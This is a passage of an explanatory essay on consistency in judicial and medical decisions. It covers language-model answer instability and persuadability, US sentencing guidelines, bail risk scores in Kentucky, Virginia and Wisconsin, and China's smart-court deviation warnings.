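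The simulation did not measure whether patients would be better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which real patients use the system. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary still recommends such models only as a second opinion until someone tests them on patients as they arrive.

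Higher accuracy also tends to bring more consistency. If MAI-DxO diagnosed the hard cases twice and got 83% right each time, it would be correct both times in at least 66% of them. Two physicians who each get 36% right can agree on the correct diagnosis in at most 36% of cases, and possibly in none. So a hospital could reduce noise by using a more accurate diagnostician, even one that did not always give the same answer.

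### Do language models give the same answer twice?

Unlike a points table, a language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, turned that randomness down as far as the settings allowed. They then gave each model the same 500 questions from real court cases repeatedly, in exactly the same words, and asked it to decide which side should win. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on about a tenth of the questions, GPT-4o on more than two-fifths and Gemini 1.5 on about half. The cases were chosen to be hard, and the models are now old.

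Tests of chatbots in medicine have found the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diagnostic Accuracy and Health Information Quality* tested chatbots twice on cases of disease in the lining of the mouth. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the most accurate, at 88.5%, and its two answers to a case were both right or both wrong about 94% of the time. The figure was about 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78% for Grok. A tool that is right 88.5% of the time would give matching results in about 80% of cases by chance, and two different wrong diagnoses also count as a match, so the 94% is less impressive than it looks.

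A court could deal with simple randomness by asking the model the same question many times and taking the majority answer. Sensitivity to wording is harder to fix, since no two case files use the same words. Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, tested models on the meaning of legal texts and found that their answers depended heavily on how he phrased the question. Two clerks who summarised the same file differently might therefore get different rulings without knowing why.

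Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, looked at a different kind of consistency. They gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decide an appeal in a simulated international war crimes case, and the versions differ in whether the defendant is portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling follows precedent. The judges were influenced by the sympathetic portrayal, while GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, was influenced only by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

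Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used newer models and a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the federal judges who had faced the same problem did so 52% of the time. A defendant's likeable qualities should not affect an appeal on a point of law, so on these two tests the models were better than the judges at treating like cases alike. But each experiment used one neatly written set of facts, without opposing lawyers arguing over the answer.

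*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how language models decide legal appeals after reading arguments from both sides. It used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all with at least one dissenting judge. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, acted as judges. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and several small models. Each model judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, then chose a winner.

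Because the advocates took either side at random, a judge who decided purely on the merits should let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference overall, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

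All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. On average the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reported that AI judges can be "very persuadable", which fits some models better than others:

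| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Strongest against weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | 60–63% | 66–79% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–70% | 83–91% |

GPT-5-nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, had the lowest score in the strongest-against-weakest contests. A low score doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement, because a judge who can't tell a good argument from a bad one also gives every advocate an even chance. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some of the models that seemed hard to persuade had this problem.

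Some persuadability is desirable. The right to a hearing would be pointless if nothing the parties argued could change the result, and a better advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. The researchers tried to separate the effect of better points from that of better presentation by giving the advocates in half of the trials a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The scores hardly changed, even though every advocate in those trials had the good points available. This suggests presentation accounted for a good part of the stronger advocates' advantage, although a strong advocate may also choose better among the same points.

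This undermines consistency, because two people with the same case could get different results from the same machine if one had a better lawyer, or a better chatbot to write the argument. The same thing happens with human judges. The main experiment did not include any, so it does not show that the models are worse than people. It also covers only hard appeals, and models may be much more consistent on routine ones. The newest models tested came out in late 2025. The large commercial models already did better than most of the others, so their successors may have improved further.

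Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that consistency is itself one obstacle to public acceptance of machines in court, because people want a judge to respond to the particular case. They cite surveys in which 79% of lawyers use language models but 96% of legal professionals think that letting AI represent clients in court "goes too far". In one survey, only 9% of American judges thought that courts should use the models.

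These figures show that people object more as the machine's role gets closer to deciding the verdict. They don't show that consistency is the reason, since people may instead worry about errors, secrecy or who takes the blame. Some of the numbers are also questionable. Zhang and Xu report that trust in AI-supported judging is only 35%, but this appears to be a 2024 Gallup figure for Americans' confidence in their courts in general.

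Acceptance may also depend on how a court presents the decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes research at University College Dublin which found that people trusted an AI-assisted ruling more, and were less inclined to appeal against an unfavourable one, when someone explained how the AI had reached it. This is reassuring only if the explanation is true, and Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's final answer occasionally contradicted the reasoning it had just written. A convincing explanation of a wrong ruling could discourage someone from appealing against it.

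### Better predictions and better decisions

Suppose a program correctly estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. Whether to release that person depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with weeks in jail for someone who has not been convicted. If jailing a defendant does half as much harm as a missed court date, a judge should jail only those whose risk is above 50%. If it does a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%. Two judges who weigh these harms differently can accept the same prediction and reach opposite decisions, and more data about defendants would not settle which judge is right.

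The New York simulation involves a choice of the same kind. A city could use the program to reduce missed court dates by about a quarter, to reduce the number of people in jail by about two-fifths, or to reduce both by less. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because New York's law gave judges a narrow aim, and they checked whether the program did worse on other things judges might care about. The program could also reduce violent crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. The researchers could run those checks because the court records contained the outcomes.

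Some aims of sentencing cannot be tested against later events. One is desert, the idea that a punishment should match how wrong the act was and how much the offender was to blame. Desert depends on the crime, so nothing that happens afterwards can show whether a sentence was deserved. A program can learn to predict which thieves will steal again, but even a thief who is certain to steal again does not deserve a harsher punishment for the first theft because of that. Another aim is mercy, which means giving someone less punishment than they deserve. Nobody can test a merciful sentence against later events either, unless they replace mercy with a prediction about who will behave well after receiving it.

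Supporters of formulas can fairly reply that equally guilty offenders deserve equal treatment, and that a noise audit can expose unequal treatment even if nobody knows the right sentence. When judges give widely different sentences for the same file, most of them must be wrong about what the offender deserves. A formula based on their average would remove that inequality but keep any harshness they share.

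Mercy is harder to reconcile with a formula. A legislature can write a rule that shortens sentences for people with young children, and courts can apply it evenly. But such a rule covers only the reasons legislators foresaw, and people often want a judge to be free to respond to others. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the judge would be departing from the formula because of a fact it leaves out, but here no later event shows whether the exception was right.

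In medicine the gap is usually smaller, because doctors and patients mostly want the same thing and can see later whether they got it. But there is still a gap. An accurate diagnosis of a slow-growing cancer in an 85-year-old man does not settle whether he should have an operation that may deprive him of his last good year, and he may be a better judge of that than any doctor or program.

The federal judges in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment let sympathy affect an appeal on a point of law, which most lawyers would call a mistake. Many people would call the same reaction mercy if the judges had been choosing the defendant's sentence. Scoring the judges only on whether they followed precedent would count it as an error in both cases.

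## Did sentencing grids and risk scores make American courts more alike?

For most of the twentieth century, American federal judges could let sympathy affect a sentence as freely as any other consideration. A judge could give an armed bank robber anything from probation to 25 years in prison without explaining the choice, and appeal courts rarely interfered. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked this power in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). He argued that under the rule of law, years of a person's life should not depend on which judge heard the case. He wanted an expert commission to write sentencing rules, with a checklist that graded the relevant facts in numbers where possible. He also suggested that computers could help judges think about sentences in an orderly way.

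Congress adopted much of this plan in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. By then its supporters could cite experiments like the one in which judges proposed sentences of between 3 and 20 years for the same file. The new US Sentencing Commission wrote the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect on 1 November 1987. The Guidelines are an algorithm written on paper, and judges had to follow them in most cases until 2005.

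### How the federal grid works

The Guidelines turn each case into two numbers. The offence level, from 1 to 43, measures the seriousness of the crime, and the criminal history category, from I to VI, measures the offender's record. A table with 258 cells gives a range of months in prison for each combination. In nearly every cell, the top of the range is at most 25% or six months above the bottom, whichever is greater.

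Suppose a man robs a bank, shows a gun, and later pleads guilty.

| Fact | Offence level |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 |
| Brandished a gun | +5 |
| Accepted responsibility | −3 |
| Total | 24 |

He has also served one two-year prison sentence, which adds three criminal history points and puts him in Category II. The cell for level 24 and Category II gives 57 to 71 months. With a clean record, his range would be 51 to 63 months. Before 2005, a judge who wanted to go outside the range generally had to find something about the case that the commission had not adequately considered.

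The federal Sentencing Guidelines use a grid rather than a risk score. The commission's staff began with about 10,000 past cases to see how judges had been sentencing, and the commissioners then deliberately raised sentences for some crimes. So the Guidelines, which were supposed to make federal sentencing more even, also made it harsher. Kentucky's legislators later used a bail score in a similar way, to make judges more lenient.

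### What happened to the gap between judges

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges who drew their cases at random from the same pool. In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, under the Guidelines, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months.

The gap between judges shrank by a third as a percentage of the average sentence but by only a fifth in months, because sentences were getting longer. The figures imply that the average rose from about 29 months before the change to 35 after it. Before 1987, a parole commission with its own guidelines also decided when to release many federal prisoners, which probably evened out some of the differences between judges. Congress abolished parole for new federal cases in the same Act, so the gap in time served may have narrowed less than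 the gap in sentences.

But comparing averages can also miss an improvement, because it cannot detect pattern noise. A grid that gives every judge the same points for the same facts should reduce this kind of noise in particular.

Critics objected that the Guidelines had moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. The bank robber's case shows how this can happen. Brandishing a gun during a violent crime is a separate federal offence, which adds at least seven years to the sentence for the robbery. If the prosecutor adds that charge, the five levels for the gun no longer apply, and the robbery alone comes to level 19, or 33 to 41 months. The extra seven years bring the minimum to 117 months instead of 57. This five-year difference, for the same conduct, comes from a choice that prosecutors make in private and rarely have to explain.

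Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Most of that gap came from prosecutors' initial charges, especially those carrying mandatory minimum sentences. A study that starts with the conviction, as most comparisons of judges do, would treat those charges as facts of the case and miss the disparity they cause.

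Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal judge, made a different complaint in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They thought sentencing should be a moral judgement that one person makes face to face with another, and that the Guidelines had turned it into a calculation. Probation officers added up the levels, lawyers argued over the arithmetic, and the judge announced a sentence that few people in the courtroom could have justified in moral terms. Their objection, like Weizenbaum's to computer judges, would hold even if every calculation were correct. Stith was also one of the researchers who found, a year later, that the gap between judges had narrowed. That finding is consistent with her complaint, because a court can treat people more equally while giving each of them less thought.

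In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the Guidelines advisory. Judges still have to calculate the range, but they can depart from it if they think another sentence would better serve the law's aims.

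*Booker* is a useful test of standardisation because it made the Guidelines advisory without changing the formula. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge under the mandatory Guidelines. After *Booker*, the difference was about twice as large. Judges appointed after the ruling followed the Guidelines less closely than colleagues who had worked under the mandatory system, so habit may have preserved some of the earlier consistency. Yang also found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimum charges depended on which judge had the case, so part of the difference came from prosecutors.

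The Sentencing Commission's own report, *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), also found that, in most of the 30 cities studied, the length of a sentence increasingly depended on which judge in the courthouse got the case. Before *Booker*, about 70% of federal sentences fell within the calculated range. By 2021, fewer than half did, although prosecutors had asked for many of the lower sentences, for example to reward people who gave evidence against others.

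Recommended sentences influence judges even when they are only advisory. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who studied this influence using mistakes officials had made on guideline worksheets. Arithmetic errors sometimes gave similar offenders different recommended sentences. Judges gave longer sentences when the mistaken recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low.

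### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky's 2011 bail law was advisory from the start. Pretrial officers in every county used the same twelve-question score, but judges could still require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants if they gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined what followed, using data on about a million criminal cases.

| | Before the law | After the law |
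|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants released without money bail | 35% | 57% |
| Moderate-risk defendants released without money bail | 15% | 31% |
| Released within three days | 63% | 67% |

Judges changed the terms of release much more than the number of people they released. This was possible because many defendants could afford bail. Someone who would once have posted $500 and gone home now went home without posting anything, which helped the defendant but did not reduce the number of people in jail. Defendants who could not pay had the most to gain. McKay describes one of them, Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set his bail at $7,500, and he spent 83 days in jail because he did not have the money.

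If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The actual increase was small, and it came with a rise in missed court dates and new arrests before trial.

The change also faded, and by 2016 more than half of the rise in release without money bail had gone. Judges drifted back towards their old habits under both the twelve-question score and the tool Kentucky replaced it with in July 2013.

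Judges given the same recommendation also differed greatly in how often they followed it. Stevenson and Doleac found that some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, rejecting the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of cases. These are raw rates, and the brief does not give the spread before 2011, so they cannot show whether judges had become more or less alike.

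McCracken and Marshall counties in Kentucky still differed in 2018. Across the state that year, nearly 60% of cases were subject to money bail, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy.

### How rural counties changed the racial gap

Before the law, rural defendants in Kentucky were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to remain in jail. Rural judges then relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, and the gap closed and then reversed, leaving urban defendants more likely to be in jail. The law made rural and urban areas more alike for a while, but nothing in it would have kept them equal.

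At the same time, the racial gap in release without money bail grew from about 2 percentage points to 10. The regional change can produce a gap like this even if the score isn't to blame and judges haven't begun treating Black defendants worse than white defendants in the same courtroom. For example, 100 white and 100 Black defendants might have the same risk level, but most of the white defendants might live in rural counties and most of the Black defendants in cities.

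| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Live in rural counties | 80 | 20 |
| Live in cities | 20 | 80 |
| Released without money before, at 30% everywhere | 30 | 30 |
| Released without money after, at 50% in rural counties and 35% in cities | 47 | 38 |

Every judge in the example treats Black and white defendants identically, and release becomes more common for both groups. A 9-point gap still appears because most of the white defendants live where judges changed more.

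Real judges may not be so even-handed, so Stevenson checked whether the law had affected racial gaps after allowing for regional differences in trends. She found no effect on the gap in actual release. The statewide gap in money bail still matters, because a Black defendant in Louisville who has to find $1,000 is no better off if white defendants there must find it too.

In a March 2024 draft of the Kentucky study, Albright compared Black and white defendants with the same risk scores. Before the law took effect, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released this way. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The main text of the 2025 version leaves out this comparison.

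Most of the difference arose because judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. This broadly agrees with Stevenson's result. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have offered judges less political protection in racially mixed places, but the data contain no direct evidence of what judges were thinking.

Albright also calculated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. Their scores were higher on average, 6.4 against 5.3, mainly because more of them had missed court dates, felony convictions or convictions for violence on their records. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, because judges' uneven use of the score added considerably to the inequality it would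 have produced on its own.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, treats the racial disparities as a result of the risk tools and suggests "perhaps completely revitalizing the algorithm itself". New weights might reduce the 3.3 points but would do little about the rest, which arose among people who had received the same recommendation from the algorithm. The article's other suggestion, to educate judges about the tools, seems to address the problem more directly.

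There was good reason to hope that more consistent courts would narrow the racial gap. Research by Feigenberg and Miller, which Albright cites, found that courts in racially mixed parts of the American South punish similar cases more harshly than courts in less mixed areas. If these courts all became equally severe, the gap would shrink even if nobody mentioned race. But that requires the harsher courts to change most, and in Kentucky the courts with more Black defendants changed least.

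### Separating the advice from the score

When judges change their decisions after receiving a new tool, it is hard to know whether they learned something about the defendant or simply reacted to being told what to do. Albright could test this in Kentucky by comparing defendants with 13 and 14 points. Their predicted risk was nearly the same, but after June 2011 the law recommended release without money bail for those with 13 points but not for those with 14.

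Defendants just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. Not all of this difference was due to the recommendation, because judges also heard the word "high" for defendants above the boundary and "moderate" for those below it. Defendants with 14 points were also more likely to have an old felony conviction.

Both of these differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation. In the spring of 2011, the jump at the same boundary was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points for the effect of the recommendation. Judges released 16% of defendants who scored 14 without requiring money bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of nearly 40%.

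The subtraction would be exact if judges had always heard the risk level before the law, but at that time officers did not have to mention it. Albright estimated how often they did by looking at the boundary between "low" and "moderate", where the label changed and the recommendation did not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges react to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The subtraction therefore removed only 80% of the effect of the label "high":

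6.2 = effect of the recommendation + 0.2 × effect of the label

The label's effect could be from zero to 8.1 points. The upper limit comes from assuming that the label explains the whole 6.5-point jump before the law (6.5 ÷ 0.8). This puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which gives the 30–40% estimate. The period before the law is the weakest part of the calculation because it lasted less than three months and included few high-scoring defendants.

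A simpler check gives a similar result. Albright looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk points. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14–15 percentage points, from 66%.

Recommendations can also make decisions harsher. In a study that Albright cites, Hausman found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after its risk tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the cause is less certain than in Kentucky.

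These estimates are averages across judges, so they don't show whether judges became more consistent with one another. An average rise of 6 points could mean that every judge became 6 points more lenient, which would leave the differences between them unchanged. It could also mean that half the judges moved by 12 points and the rest ignored the law. The racial results suggest something closer to the second possibility.

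### Virginia's low-risk offenders

Virginia put a risk score into its sentencing guidelines. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in the 1990s, and its legislators worried about overcrowded prisons. They asked the sentencing commission to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them to probation, a community programme or a shorter stay in jail. Virginia adopted the tool statewide in 2002. It covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison, and judges still made the final decision.

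Virginia's courts used the risk tool very unevenly. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of the people the tool classed as low risk, while the most lenient diverted nearly 70%, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Across counties, the share ranged from 15% to 72%, with no clear regional pattern. Among all offenders the tool covered, the share diverted hardly changed, from 34% before the statewide launch to 33% after it.

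Judges' preferences explain only some of this. In a survey for Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, a strong majority of Virginia judges said their area had too few alternatives to prison. The study also found that judges used alternative sentences more where behavioural health services were more available. A judge cannot send someone to a treatment programme that does not exist, however clear the recommendation. Like the minimum waiting times in parts of England, this territorial inequality would remain even if all the decision-makers agreed.

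The tool did affect individual sentences. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared nonviolent offenders just on either side of the low-risk cut-off. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Overall, judges shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores, and the total stayed the same. If the score had given judges better information about risk, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to rely on the score less over time.

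One reason was a disagreement about what makes two cases similar. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them more points. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. After Virginia adopted the tool, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older offenders, and their sentences lengthened by 12% on the same comparison. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

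If judges across the state were making the same allowance for age, they were consistent with each other and disagreed only with the formula. A study that counted every departure from the score as inconsistency would misclassify this leniency. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to make the same allowance in bail decisions. They argue that simulations such as the New York study may have counted some of judges' reluctance to jail young people as errors in prediction.

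The study found that risk scores had no effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, although a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants remains possible. However, in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk label, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in these courts were also harsher towards them than towards white defendants with the same score. These courts came closest to using the tool as its designers intended, so better compliance would not necessarily have made treatment more equal by race.

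Virginia also gave judges a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum. Legislators wanted longer sentences, but sentences fell on average, perhaps because a low score made judges feel safer about being lenient.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies of Kentucky and Virginia compare courts before and after a reform, so other changes at the same time could distort the results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which many American counties and several whole states use. The PSA adds up points for nine facts, and its designers set the weights using about 750,000 past cases. It needs no interview, which removes one source of variation in Kentucky's old checklist.

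In the trial, the court gave the judge the PSA report and its recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and withheld both in the others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The report made little overall difference to bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were signs that the report made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. The study found little effect on racial differences.

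In a follow-up, *Does AI Help Human Make Better Decisions?*, Imai and other colleagues tested whether the report made decisions more accurate and found no significant improvement. Following the PSA's recommendations in every case would generally have done worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. This is a reason against making compliance compulsory to fix uneven compliance, at least with this tool. The findings also contrast with the simulated gains in New York, where researchers built a more complex program for the city's own defendants.

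Because the trial was randomised, it is good evidence about whether the report changed decisions in Dane County. It is much weaker evidence about consistency between courts, because it covered only one county. Still, a report that hardly changes decisions in one county is unlikely to bring them closer to decisions elsewhere.

### When advice brings courts together

A recommendation narrows the gap between two courts only if the one further from the recommendation moves more. Suppose a lenient judge releases 70% of low-risk defendants without money bail, a strict judge releases 10%, and the state recommends releasing them all. If each judge starts following the recommendation in a third of the cases where they would have demanded money, the lenient judge's rate rises to 80% and the strict judge's to 40%. The gap falls from 60 points to 40. If only the lenient judge follows the recommendation,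 in half of those cases, that judge's rate rises to 85% and the gap grows to 75 points.

Both seem to have happened in Kentucky. Rural judges had been stricter and responded more, so the gap between rural and other areas closed and then reversed. Judges with more Black defendants responded less, so the racial gap grew. Legislators could not control either response because they had left each judge free to decide how seriously to take the law.

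The mandatory federal Guidelines limited how far any judge could depart from the prescribed range. They have the best evidence of narrowing differences between judges, and those differences grew again after the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory. The mandatory Guidelines also made the system harsher, gave prosecutors more power and, if Stith and Cabranes are right, left judges less room to use their judgement. A rule standardises only what happens after someone has supplied its inputs. Two federal judges may calculate the same range from the same charges, but the prosecutors in their districts may bring different charges for the same robbery.

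Kentucky later tried a rule for minor cases, under which court staff release eligible people without contacting a judge. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the programme cut the total hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Some strict judges ignored the recommendation, but they cannot ignore this rule because they never receive the cases. The programme also avoids much of the objection to mandatory sentencing, because it can only release people.

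Advice to judges can accompany a large change if other things support it, as in New Jersey, where the jail population fell steeply under a bail reform that included a risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and that two governors in a row supported the reform. But Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a jailed one who would not have. New Jersey's reform had many parts, so nobody can credit the fall to the risk score alone. A smaller jail population also does not show that the state's counties now make the same decisions.

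## What happened when courts in China and Malaysia were shown a recommended sentence?

In some Chinese courts, software compares a judge's draft sentence with the one it predicted, and a judge whose draft differs too much must justify the difference to the court's leaders. That takes more effort than it did in Kentucky, where judges could reject a recommendation with a few words to a pretrial officer.

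The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, hopes to use AI to achieve the official aim of "similar judgments for similar cases". China Justice Observer, a website about Chinese law, explains that a judge's ruling should be consistent with earlier rulings by the same court, by the court above it, and in other similar cases that serve as guidance.

Similar cases have often ended differently in different parts of China. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System* attributes this to uneven economic development, differences in judges' ability and interference by local authorities. Software can do little about uneven development, but it might help a poorly trained judge find the right law. If it records every step, it might also make it harder for a local official to pressure a judge unnoticed.

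### From search to alarm

The process begins with a search for earlier cases. Precedents do not generally bind Chinese courts, but guidance from July 2020 requires judges to look for them in some cases. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), these include cases where the legal principles are unclear, cases due to go before a committee of judges, and cases where a court president or division head orders a search.

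The judge looks first at "guiding cases" chosen by the Supreme People's Court, then at that court's model cases and judgments, then at the provincial high court's cases, and finally at judgments of the next court up and the judge's own court. The judge can stop after finding a similar case in any category. The last two categories are local, so judges in two provinces may both search properly, follow what they find and still give different sentences for the same crime.

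In 2024 the Supreme People's Court added a national database of reference cases. Judges must search it and rule in line with similar cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024). But they may not use a reference case as the legal basis of a judgment, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (2024).

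The recommended sentence can depend heavily on which cases count as similar. Software could match a thief who repaid the victim with everyone who stole the same amount, or only with others who repaid, and the two groups would probably have different average sentences. Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often determine which cases count as similar.

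Some systems also recommend a sentence. A district court in Shandong province tried sentencing software in 2006. In a drunk-driving case today, a judge in Shanghai, Hainan or Guangzhou might select the blood alcohol level and the cost of the damage, then see the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge can disregard that average, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice.

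The high court in Jiangsu province goes a step further, with a platform that compares the predicted sentence with the actual one, calculates a "deviance ratio" and issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose it predicts 20 months for a theft and the judge drafts 14. If the ratio is the gap divided by the prediction, it is 30%, and a threshold of 25% would trigger a warning. Sentences of 16 and 24 months would both pass, so two judges could still differ by eight months over the same theft. The ratio would be 30% whether the judge was careless or the thief had unusually strong grounds for leniency.

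After an alert, Luo writes, the judge must justify the departure to court leaders before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a "correction" automatically.

### Must judges explain every departure?

Under China's 2020 national guidance, a judge who has to search for similar cases must record how the search was done and how the results were used. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) explains that this record can go in the trial report, which the parties and their lawyers never see, or in a separate report in the case file. The requirement is narrower than some news reports have said, which is that judges must explain in writing every time they reject a computer's recommendation.

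The judgment must address an earlier case only if a prosecutor or a party has relied on it as a guiding case. The court must then say whether it referred to that case, and why. If they cite any other kind of case, the judge may respond at the hearing instead. These rules do not cover sentences predicted by software.

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also contains no duty to explain. It gives users the right to decide whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it. The duty that Luo describes therefore seems to come from particular platforms and the people who manage them. If so, judges in some courts may have to explain departures that judges elsewhere could make without explanation, even though the policy is meant to promote uniformity.

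### Assistance and control

The 2022 opinions also state that AI must never decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that its results are for reference only. In his annual work report in March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, said that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

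Judges in one Jiangsu court, however, told Luo that their platform, which drafts whole judgments from templates, offers "multiple-choice justice" and leaves them little room to add their own views. This testimony comes from a single court, and Luo does not count how often judges there changed the draft. The judges' account does not necessarily contradict the official position, because a judge can keep full legal responsibility for a judgment and still find it hard to depart from the draft.

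In *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, Papagianneas and Junius (2023) examined official plans, rules and case studies. They describe Faxin, a national system that warns judges whose rulings are far from the average in similar cases, and note that such departures may harm a judge's career. In Jiangxi province, a case-management platform records what each judge does under a personal account, and the record may affect performance assessments. Judges also bear lifelong responsibility for their decisions. A provincial high court quoted by Luo described the change as "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

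Many foreign scholars treat this loss of independence as an unfortunate side effect. Papagianneas and Junius think the reformers may have wanted it, since official documents link fairness with consistent procedure and close supervision. The 2022 opinions promise that AI will only assist, but they also encourage courts to develop deviation warnings. According to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026), Zhang's 2026 report also promoted review by senior court leaders and a single platform for supervising each case from start to finish.

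If Papagianneas and Junius are right, the power that judges lose goes mainly to their superiors and the Communist Party, who can now check far more cases than they could by reading files. Someone facing a corrupt or badly trained local judge might welcome the extra supervision, but a defendant in a politically sensitive case has much less reason to welcome it.

### Shanghai's "206" system

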